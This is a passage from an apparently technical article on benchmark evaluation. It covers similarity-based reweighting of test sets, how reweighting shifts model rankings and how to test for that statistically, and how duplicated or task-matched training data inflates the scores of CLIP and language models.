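Brenning and Suesse tested the methods on artificial maps, where they could calculate the true error. Each map had a trend from west to east and random variation that also grew towards the east. They drew 200 measurements at random, in ten clusters, or preferentially towards one end of the map. They then trained two kinds of model, predicted the values on a grid of 10,000 points and compared the true error with each method's estimate. They repeated this 100 times for each setting.

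Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error for clustered and preferential sampling. Holding out whole regions tended to overestimate it, particularly for random and preferential sampling. Distance weighting removed the bias for clustered sampling, where distance was the main difference between the held-out points and the map. It did not remove the bias for preferential sampling, where the measurements also came disproportionately from one end of the map and the values at the two ends were not equally predictable.

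Target weighting with distance and west–east position gave nearly unbiased estimates for all three sampling methods and both models, as did importance weighting with an estimated ratio. However, target weighting made the estimates less precise, reducing the effective sample size to 58% of the full number for clustered sampling and 40% for preferential sampling. The most detailed version, which matched more properties in finer classes, reduced it to 13% and 19%, respectively, although its estimates were no worse on average.

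Both methods also needed held-out points at the right distances from the training data. Brenning and Suesse created distant points by deleting all training data within a chosen radius of the held-out point and retraining. People testing a finished language model can't do this, so their test set has to contain enough unfamiliar samples from the start.

Distance weighting, the method most closely related to weighting by similarity band, fails with preferential sampling. Weighting by similarity band could also fail, because matching the target's similarity scores is not enough if the test and the target differ in something else that affects accuracy.

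### Nitrogen dioxide in Germany

Brenning and Suesse then applied the methods to a map of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic and other combustion. They used annual averages for 2018 from 503 monitoring stations to predict the concentration on a 2 km grid covering Germany. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country.

Two differences between the stations and the map affect the estimate in opposite directions. Most of the map is further from a station than the stations are from each other, which should make the map harder to predict. But most of the map is rural, and the variance that a simple model left unexplained was three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones.

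The urban–rural difference mattered more. Target weighting and importance weighting typically gave errors 15–35% lower than the other methods, including distance weighting. A rough calculation shows that the urban–rural mix alone could produce a drop of this size. If the squared error is 3 in urban areas and 1 in rural areas, the average is 2 when half the stations are urban, but 1.04 when weighted to match a map that is 2% urban. The square root falls from 1.41 to 1.02, or by 28%.

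Standard validation therefore seems to have made the map look worse than it was. A rule that always gives unfamiliar places more weight would have pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. This case is weaker evidence than the simulations because the true error is unknown, as nobody measured the pollutant at a random sample of places across Germany. The result also depended largely on a small group of stations, with an effective sample size of only 63.

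### Plain accuracy has a target too

Leaving every weight at 1 means using the test set's own mix of questions as the target. Often nobody chose that mix deliberately, and it may reflect which questions were easy to collect or which topics its creators knew best.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Both averages are correct, but they describe different populations. Gans argues that AI users similarly spend more of their time in the gaps in a model's knowledge than a count of the gaps would suggest.

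A benchmark can also have too many questions on some topics and too few on others. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups of related questions and removed some questions from the overrepresented groups. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark.

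For difficulty, Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much the choice of target can matter. Place the questions on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Let D be how far, on average, questions would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the target's. Let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another changes along the scale. Then

change in the lead ≤ L × D.

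If the three bands in the example sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, turning the test's mix into the 20%, 30%, 50% target means moving 40% of the samples from one end to the other, so D = 0.4. B's lead over A is −5, 2 and 12 points in the three bands. It changes fastest between the last two, by 10 points over half the scale, so L = 20. The lead can therefore change by at most D × L = 8 points, and it changes by 6.8. If one model had been more than 8 points ahead in plain accuracy, this target could not have reversed the order.

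Some difficulty levels may have no questions to weight. On HumanEval, the largest gap between neighbouring questions covers 16.5% of the difficulty scale. A model could improve considerably within that gap without its score changing.

### When the target is unknown

A leaderboard's users have different data, so no single target is right for all of them. The best solution is to publish the accuracy and number of samples in each band, so that users can calculate a score for their own mix, and to add scores for a few clearly described targets. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does something similar with four benchmarks. It weights them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then repeats the comparison with equal weights and with weights that favour particular tasks. It also does not treat small differences in the weighted score as decisive.

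It can help to report the point at which two models tie. If 30% of the target data has medium similarity, models A and B tie when about 17% has low similarity. A user may not know whether 30% or 50% of their data has low similarity, but B is the better choice either way because both figures are above 17%.

If there has to be one score, the equal weights that Sun and colleagues recommend are a reasonable default. They justify this choice with a worst-case argument. Suppose we know that B's leads in the three bands are −5, 2 and 12 points, but not which lead belongs to which band. Equal weights give B an overall lead of 3 points in every case, while the test's weights of 60%, 30% and 10% could give anything from −1.2 to 7.3 points.

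They also tried this default on eight mathematics benchmarks. They removed questions from each benchmark to even out the spread of difficulty, then checked how well its ranking of models agreed with the average of the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, compared with about 0.90 when questions were removed at random. Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three did not improve at all. Agreement with other mathematics benchmarks is also weak evidence of how models will rank on any particular user's data.

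Giving every level equal weight also depends on the scale, as equal-width bands did with the Dice and Sokal measures. Equal weighting is therefore a convention that a report has to define.

Sometimes users can say which models they prefer but can't describe their data. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) learns a weight for each question so that the benchmark's ranking matches people's preferences between models. Weights learned from small and medium-sized models also helped rank much larger ones. The resulting score predicts which model people will prefer, but it doesn't measure accuracy on any specified population.

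Evaluators should fix the targets before they see the results, whatever method they use. In the table of implied targets, A wins in the first two rows and B wins in the other four, so anyone who picks a target after seeing the results can choose whether A or B wins.

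## What reweighting does to model rankings

New weights change every model's score, but they change the ranking only if some models gain or lose more than others.

### When the order can change

If all models share the same weights, one model's lead over another is

weighted lead = Σ (band's share of the total weight) × (lead in that band).

Two models can therefore swap ranks only if each leads in at least one band. WOOD gives more weight to unfamiliar samples, so it can reverse a lead only if that lead comes mainly from samples that resemble the training data.

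The contrast between the bands also has to be large. With three equal bands and weights of 1, 2 and 3,

weighted lead = plain lead − (lead in the most similar band − lead in the least similar band) / 6.

A model that is 2 points ahead in plain accuracy falls behind after reweighting only if its lead is more than 12 points larger in the most similar band than in the least similar one, so these weights will mostly reorder models that were already close.

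WMProb is an exception because it weights samples by each model's own confidence. The weights differ between models, so a model can rank below another even if it is the most accurate in every band.

### Ten models on film reviews

Mishra and Arunkumar found that 9 of their 10 models changed position on IMDb when they replaced accuracy with the WOOD score. A word2vec CNN, a small convolutional network that detects short patterns of words, rose from fourth to first, passing RoBERTa, BERT-Large and BERT-Base. They concluded that it generalised best of the ten to OOD data.

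Their tables list the models in order for each version of the score, which makes it possible to calculate how far the rankings differ. Kendall's τ, used earlier to compare caption metrics with people, also works for two rankings of the same models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models form 45 pairs. On IMDb, accuracy and the overall WOOD score rank 8 of these pairs in opposite orders, so τ = (37 − 8) / 45 = 0.64. On SST-2 they reverse 7 pairs, and τ is 0.69. On IMDb, the three simplest models stayed in the bottom three places, and the top four stayed in the top four.

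The result also depends on the number of bands. These are the IMDb rankings compared with accuracy:

| Version of the WOOD score | Models that moved | Pairs reversed | τ | Leader | Place of the word2vec CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bands | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | RoBERTa | 4th |
| 3 equal bands | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | BERT-Base | 4th |
| 4 equal bands | 6 | 4 | 0.82 | BERT-Base | 3rd |
| 5 equal bands | 5 | 3 | 0.87 | BERT-Base | 4th |
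| 6 equal bands | 8 | 6 | 0.73 | BERT-Base | 2nd |
| 7 equal bands | 9 | 8 | 0.64 | BERT-Base | 2nd |
| Overall score | 9 | 8 | 0.64 | Word2vec CNN | 1st |

The CNN comes first only in the last row. Mishra and Arunkumar don't define the "overall score", but it is probably the version with continuous weights, since their tables for WSBias include such a version. On SST-2, the three transformers kept the top three places in every version.

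The pattern across bands also casts doubt on whether the CNN generalises best. With seven similarity bands, it reportedly beat the transformers in the second, third, fourth, sixth and seventh. RoBERTa's higher accuracy would then have to come from the first and fifth. If the CNN were better on unfamiliar reviews, its lead should grow more steadily as similarity falls.

The tables also show the same order for all nine values of b, the share of the training data used for the similarity score. At b = 100%, continuous weights are nearly equal, so if the overall score uses them, the CNN is unlikely to have overtaken RoBERTa unless their accuracies were almost the same. The paper's charts of the scores have no error bars, so it is unclear which of these swaps could be due to chance.

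### Why counting moved models exaggerates

Reweighting changed the rank of 9 of the 10 models but reversed the order of only 8 of the 45 pairs. On average, a random shuffle also moves nine models, but it reverses 22.5 pairs. The number of models that move can exaggerate how much a ranking changed, because moving one model from last place to first changes all ten positions and reverses only 9 pairs.

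WMProb changed the rank of 6 of the 10 models on IMDb, but only because three pairs of adjacent models swapped places. Another version of the same score also reversed the order of three pairs but changed the rank of only five models.

Counting the models that moved can even lead to the wrong conclusion about which score changes the ranking more. Mishra and Arunkumar write that WOOD changed it more than WSBias, and WOOD did move one more model (9 compared with 8). But the version of WSBias that moved 8 models reversed the order of 10 pairs, while WOOD reversed 8. This comparison is tentative because the band-based WSBias rankings for IMDb and SST-2 are identical, possibly through a copying error, even though the accuracy rankings differ.

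In the 2022 version of the work, Mishra and colleagues again find that 9 of 10 models change rank on IMDb. On SST-2 only 3 of 10 do, compared with 8 under the earlier overall score. If those three models were next to each other in the ranking, only 2 of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

### Testing the two-model example

Models A and B from the earlier examples also swap places. A leads by 1.2 points in plain accuracy, but B leads by 1.2 points with WOOD's stepped per-sample weights and by 5.6 points for the user who expects half of their data to be unfamiliar. With only 100 samples in the low-similarity band, chance could have a large effect on these leads.

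The standard error of a lead is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. If the two models make their mistakes independently,

(standard error)² = Σ qₖ² · (aₖ(1 − aₖ) + bₖ(1 − bₖ)) / nₖ,

where qₖ is a band's share of the total weight, nₖ its number of samples, and aₖ and bₖ the two models' accuracies in it. The stepped weights give the bands shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. The standard error is then about 2.0 points, so B's lead of 1.2 points could easily be chance. For the user with mostly unfamiliar data it is about 3.6 points, and the interval around B's lead of 5.6 runs from −1.5 to 12.7. A's original lead is no more certain, with a standard error of 1.4. The weights have replaced one uncertain order with another.

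There is better evidence that the two models have different strengths. B is 5 points behind in the high-similarity band and 12 points ahead in the low-similarity one. The 17-point difference between the bands has a 95% interval of about 3 to 31 points.

### Paired tests

Models rarely make their mistakes independently, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question tends to defeat all of them. A paired test allows for this by using only the samples that exactly one model got right, as in the earlier comparison. If B alone is right on a share u of a band's samples and A alone on a share v, the squared standard error of B's lead in that band is

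(u + v − (u − v)²) / n.

If the models made mistakes independently, B alone would be right on 31 of the 100 low-similarity samples and A alone on 19, which is the less favourable of the two splits considered earlier. Suppose instead that the models agree more often, with A alone right on 36, 15 and 6 samples in the high, middle and low bands, and B alone right on 6, 21 and 18. The accuracies stay the same, but the standard errors of the differences in accuracy are smaller.

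| Score | Lead | Standard error, independent mistakes | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | A by 1.2 points | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| WOOD, stepped weights per sample | B by 1.2 points | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| User with mostly unfamiliar data | B by 5.6 points | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The interval for the last lead is now 0.8 to 10.4 points, so this user has good reason to choose B. The other two leads are still too small to be sure of.

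A paired bootstrap does the same job without a formula:

1. Draw as many samples from the test set as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' weighted scores on this draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If the weights are meant to match a target population, it makes sense to draw test samples separately within each difficulty band, so that every draw has the same mix of difficulties. An easy draw raises both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of this shared variation. Comparing a separate interval for each model would not remove it. The method also works for scores that are not simple averages, such as Kendall's τ. In their audit of caption metrics, Zhang and colleagues drew whole images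 with all their captions and ratings, because samples that share an image are not independent.

A leaderboard also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If ten models were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at the usual 5% level would still produce about two significant differences by chance. Zhang and colleagues used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests and keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%.

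The bootstrap measures only the variation due to the choice of test samples, not the randomness of training. Two training runs of the same caption metric could differ by more than two different metrics did, so Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs where they could.

### Rankings that barely moved

When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated images in the CIFAR test sets, all six of their models lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. The order stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places. Their error rates went from 3.89% and 3.90%, a difference of one image in 10,000, to 4.25% and 4.20%, a difference of five images. Both gaps are too small to show which model is better.

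The order was stable on CIFAR-100 because the models lost similar amounts of accuracy, between 2.3 and 3.5 points, while their original error rates spanned 10.8 points. The best model lost the least, so its lead over the worst grew to 12.0 points. Progress on this benchmark therefore did not come only from better memorisation of duplicates.

Barz and Denzler caution that all six models they tested could have memorised the entire training set. Smaller models that generalise just as well but can't memorise the duplicates would have scored lower on the original test, so their inventors may never have published them. A comparison of well-known models can't reveal this distortion.

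Difficulty weights also barely changed the average score in *KGHaluBench*. This benchmark draws new questions for each run and multiplies the run's accuracy by

difficulty of the run's questions / average difficulty of all runs.

The weight applies to a whole run, so it can't favour a model for doing well on the hard questions in that run. Weighting made scores slightly more stable, reducing the typical variation between a model's runs from 2.57 to 2.45 points. The difficulty estimates were only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between a question's estimated difficulty and the score models got on it.

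The paper lists each model's weighted score but not its plain accuracy, so the effect of weighting on the ranking is unknown. Some places were uncertain in any case. Grok-4 was second with 63.66% and GPT-4.1 third with 63.60%, a gap of 0.06 points. Each score is an average of ten runs with a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.1. A paired test of individual questions isn't possible when the models answer different ones.

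### Random weights on language-model benchmarks

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues reweighted four benchmarks for language models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. The models are far out of date, but the method is still instructive. They did not base any of the weights on similarity to training data.

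One experiment grouped questions by which models had answered them correctly and based the weights on the groups. Some versions gave more weight to questions typical of their group, others gave more to atypical ones, and one kept only a single question per group. Some models moved as many as five places in the rankings. Because the groups came from the answers of the models being ranked, these weights are circular, like the model-based difficulty scores described earlier.

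Another experiment used 100,000 sets of random weights, drawn so that every possible set was equally likely. On ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles, reversals occurred in less than 0.01%.

These results mostly measure sampling error, rather than differences in what users need. Drawing weights in this way is called the Bayesian bootstrap, and it is paired because all models get the same weights. The top two models swapped places in half of the draws, which means they were practically tied on ANLI's 1,200 questions.

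Random weights also cover a much narrower range of targets than they seem to. If 10% of the 1,200 questions are of one kind, that kind gets between 8% and 12% of the total weight in about 95% of draws, because the high and low weights within it average out. The draws almost never represent a user who needs half of the weight on unfamiliar samples, so two models that kept their order in every draw could still swap places for that user.

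### 33 caption metrics without the duplicates

The largest change in rank in any of these studies came from removing duplicates, not from reweighting. Zhang and colleagues ranked 33 metrics for image captions. They retrained the learned metrics without the duplicates where necessary, and left Rigel out of the rankings for Polaris, Spica and Nebula.

On Polaris, the version of Pearl trained with duplicates would have ranked first, but the retrained version ranked twelfth. Retraining lowered Pearl's score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.9 points separating first place from twelfth. It lowered DENEB's score by 0.6 points, which moved DENEB from eighth place to tenth.

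The inflated version of Pearl beat every ranked metric in 99.8% of bootstrap draws. A paired test can show that a lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't detect overlap, because the duplicates help the same model in every draw.

The audit also gives some idea of whether weighting by similarity would have helped. The top-ranked metric was a zero-shot judge, the same general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues compared with Rigel. The inflated Pearl's lead over the judge was 1.5 points on the duplicated samples (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) and −1.2 points on samples with unseen images (−3.5 to 0.9). Giving enough weight to the unseen images would therefore have favoured the judge, as retraining did. But only 2,279 of the 26,122 samples have unseen images, too few to determine which metric ranks higher.

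Leaving out a different group of samples consistently reversed the order of two metrics. About a quarter of the samples in the three recent test sets have the lowest possible human score, mostly because the caption doesn't fit the image at all. CLIP-S, which compares the embeddings of the image and the caption, beat BLEU-1, which counts words shared with human captions, on all three sets, but BLEU-1 won on all three without the lowest-scored samples. CLIP-S is good at spotting a caption that belongs to another picture, while BLEU-1 is better at ranking captions that roughly fit, so the better choice depends on how many obvious mismatches the user expects.

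Many of the other differences were too small for the tests to detect. The best eight metrics on each test set form 28 pairs, and the table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction. It also shows how many metrics were in the leading group, which consists of the top metric and those not significantly below it.

| Test set | Samples | Pairs separated, out of 28 | Metrics in the leading group |
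|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 26,122 | 12 | 3 |
| Spica | 15,238 | 10 | 3 |
| Nebula | 3,298 | 1 | 7 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 16,992 | 15 | 1 |
| Composite | 11,982 | 20 | 2 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830 | 12 | 3 |

Each test set separated at least 72% of all pairs of ranked metrics, so the sets can be used to distinguish good metrics from poor ones. They are much less effective for ordering the best metrics, and the number of samples in a set is a poor predictor of how well it orders them. Composite separated more of the top pairs than Polaris with less than half as many samples, because many Polaris samples are obvious mismatches or repeated ratings of the same caption.

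The choice of test set can greatly affect how the three learned metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl compare. After the duplicates were removed from the training data, only one of the nine pairwise comparisons on Polaris, Spica and Nebula was significant, with Polos ahead of Pearl on Polaris, and the order changed from set to set. On the three older test sets, eight of the nine comparisons were significant, and the order was always Pearl, DENEB, Polos.

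## Models trained on web-scale data

Weighting by similarity only works if some test samples resemble the training data and others do not. That was a reasonable assumption for a classifier trained on 25,000 film reviews, but large language and image models train on so much of the public web that almost any test sample may resemble something in their training data. Every exercise in MBPP had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so the benchmark has no new samples to weight more heavily.

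### CLIP and the sketches

CLIP, an early test case, is an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. It classifies a picture by picking the closest match among captions such as "a photo of a dog", so researchers can test it on ImageNet's classes without training it on ImageNet. CLIP did unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of those classes designed to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Such models do badly on it.

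But the web contains many drawings. LAION-400M, the set of about 400 million captioned web images used to train the open version of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) scored each sketch by its cosine similarity to the nearest LAION image. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close neighbour (a similarity of about 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

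They then retrained CLIP without the close neighbours. They started from about 200 million images, which they had deduplicated and combined with ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the nearest ImageNet training image was, so that the web data was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. The table gives the accuracy of four of the resulting models. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes.

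| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | none | 50.2% | 72.9% | 68.7% |
| Without close neighbours of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| Without close neighbours of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| Without close neighbours of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.1% |

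Removing the sketches' close neighbours from CLIP's training set lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. Its accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the smaller training set probably didn't cause the drop. Based on the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on sketches, a model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP on photographs should classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's advantage over such a model was therefore about 36 points, and the close neighbours explain roughly 15% of that advantage.

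The 34-point difference between sketches with and without near-copies would alone suggest a much larger effect, possibly because the sketches without near-copies are also harder for other reasons.

### Removing a whole style

Deleting training images that closely resemble test images leaves most drawings in place. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned dataset were still renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures).

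The follow-up removed the whole style from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, and set the cut-off so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural really were. They trained one CLIP model on the resulting 57 million photographs and another on the same number of random LAION images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which had at least 5% of their images in the wrong style.

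| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on random web images, and this ratio changed little from 4 million to 57 million training images. The photographs-only model scored higher on the original rendition test sets (22.0%) than on the cleaned ones, probably because some of the original "renditions" were photographs.

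The two studies are compatible. Having millions of drawings of all sorts in the training data adds far more to accuracy on test sketches than any particular near-copy, which adds little. A nearest-neighbour score detects the near-copies but misses most of the other drawings.

No choice of weights can correct this. A weighted accuracy without a penalty can't fall below the accuracy in the lowest band, and accuracy was about 35% even on the least familiar sketches. Giving them all of the weight would still leave the score far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model or the 17.8% of the photographs-only model, though this comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ. The sketches in the lowest band have no close neighbour, but their style is familiar.

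Whether CLIP's original score was too high depends on what someone wants to know. A user who needs to sort drawings benefits from CLIP's training on drawings, so the original score describes that case fairly well. The score would mislead someone whose images are in a style rare on the web. The test contains no such images, so importance weighting can't help that person either.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

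The MuSR experiment described earlier was one of a series on language models. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half, finetuned Olmo 3 Instruct on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts about two suspects' means, motives and opportunities, so they could generate a new story from the same tree or change branches that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, they reworded the text, shuffled the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and had Claude write different Python solutions.

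As a first control, they tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had improved at that kind of task in general. The related benchmark was TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. As a second control, they finetuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's training data that were most similar to the test questions but were not duplicates. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the model before finetuning.

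| Benchmark | Finetuning data | Half with duplicates | Half without | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | −14.0 | – |
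| MBPP | Exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |

The standard errors of the underlying accuracies run from about 1.5 to 4 points, so the small changes may be chance.

MuSR shows what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation, a gain on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 gets about 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, and a test this hard for the model might not show a real improvement in solving mysteries.

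The other two benchmarks gave different results. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and combining all three kinds of change lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Those results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores on HumanEval more than on MBPP itself. That looks like ordinary progress in programming, so the gain on MBPP is not shallow by this definition.

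### A more realistic dose

In these experiments the model trained on little besides duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also mixed duplicates into ordinary finetuning data, at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which was four duplicates of a given test question per 10,000 training examples. They replaced 500 of 10,000 clean examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A third version of the data had 500 exact copies instead. The table gives MuSR accuracy after ten passes over the data.

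| Model | Half of the test | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | With duplicates | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Without | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | With duplicates | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Without | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | With duplicates | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Without | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

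On the half without duplicates, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher when trained on semantic duplicates of the other half than when trained on clean data. The result is least certain for Olmo 3, which showed no difference after five passes. Part of its later difference arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Calling this dose a "natural rate" is generous, because the rate comes from MBPP's basic exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's training data. The experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark of long mysteries were duplicated as widely as one of short programming exercises.

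Even so, the results show how much inflation a comparison within one benchmark can miss. With semantic duplicates in its training data, Qwen3.5 scored 77.6% on the duplicated questions and 74.7% on the rest, an average of about 76.2%. It would have scored 62.8% with clean data, so the duplicates added 13.4 points. Giving the duplicated questions zero weight lowers the score to 74.7%, which removes only 1.5 of those points. With exact duplicates, the same correction lowers the score from 87.5% to 75.0% and removes about half of the inflation. Reweighting therefore works worst for semantic duplicates, which are also the hardest to find.

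The gain on the other half can't come from recall of those questions, so it may not be inflation. The model may have had useful practice at murder mysteries, and new mysteries unrelated to any test question might have helped as much. Spiesberger and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their results with two teachers suggest that practice matters. In a shorter version of the first experiment, exact duplicates with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 brought Olmo 3 to 87.1% on MuSR, and solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini brought it to 82.5%. The teachers score 91.6% and 84.0%. Olmo 3 seems to have learned much of each teacher's way of solving these puzzles.

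They also mention a more basic objection, that developers may not need models that generalise to unfamiliar tasks if they can put every common task into the training data. In that case a gain from practice is welcome, but a MuSR score is no longer a good measure of reasoning on other problems.

### Similar texts that did not help

Finetuning on similar texts that were not duplicates had no clear benefit on any of the three benchmarks, and it hurt performance on ZebraLogic. This counts against using a similarity score, which would treat such texts as overlap and lower the weight of test questions similar to them.

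This result is stronger evidence on some benchmarks than on others. For MuSR, the highest cosine similarity to any training text was only about 0.4, so it is not surprising that the most similar texts did not help. Most of the close matches for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles, which may have taught the model to give answers that are too simple. MBPP is the best test because it had close matches in the training data. Its gain was 2.4 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so a small benefit remains possible.

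Related data clearly does help in much larger quantities. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 models, some of which were trained on web text chosen to match the training questions of standard benchmarks. The researchers had removed the test questions. Models trained on the matched text performed as well on benchmarks as those trained with the best existing selection methods, using 35–55% of the compute, but their broader abilities suffered. A developer can thus raise a benchmark score considerably without training on a copy of any test question, and the increase is not necessarily concentrated in the questions with the closest neighbours in the training data.

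### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this practice "training on the test task" and propose a remedy. The term means using knowledge of the kind of question in a test to train a model, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. They do not regard it as cheating, but developers do it to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare.

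They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had any finetuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N,

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

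They then trained every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models led the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Giving the practice to all the older models removed this gap. The researchers also changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in the standard format, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. They led by 11–12 points when the same questions were multiple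 choice with lettered options. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to the standard format of the other two tests made the lead disappear. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

Weighting test questions by their similarity to the training data could not have detected the effect of practice at multiple choice. Such practice helps with every question in the test, whether or not the training data contains similar ones, so it leaves no unaffected questions for comparison.

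Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and everyone took it up. However, giving every model the same practice measures how good a model will be after someone has adapted it to the task, and people who use a model without adapting it do benefit from its earlier practice. The remedy also requires finetuning every model in the comparison, which outsiders generally can't do on equal terms with closed models.

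The choice of practice data also affects accuracy. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, finetuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a 500-problem test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning. The model then answers the unlabelled test questions many times and receives a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. Results varied by less than 1 point depending on the example chosen.

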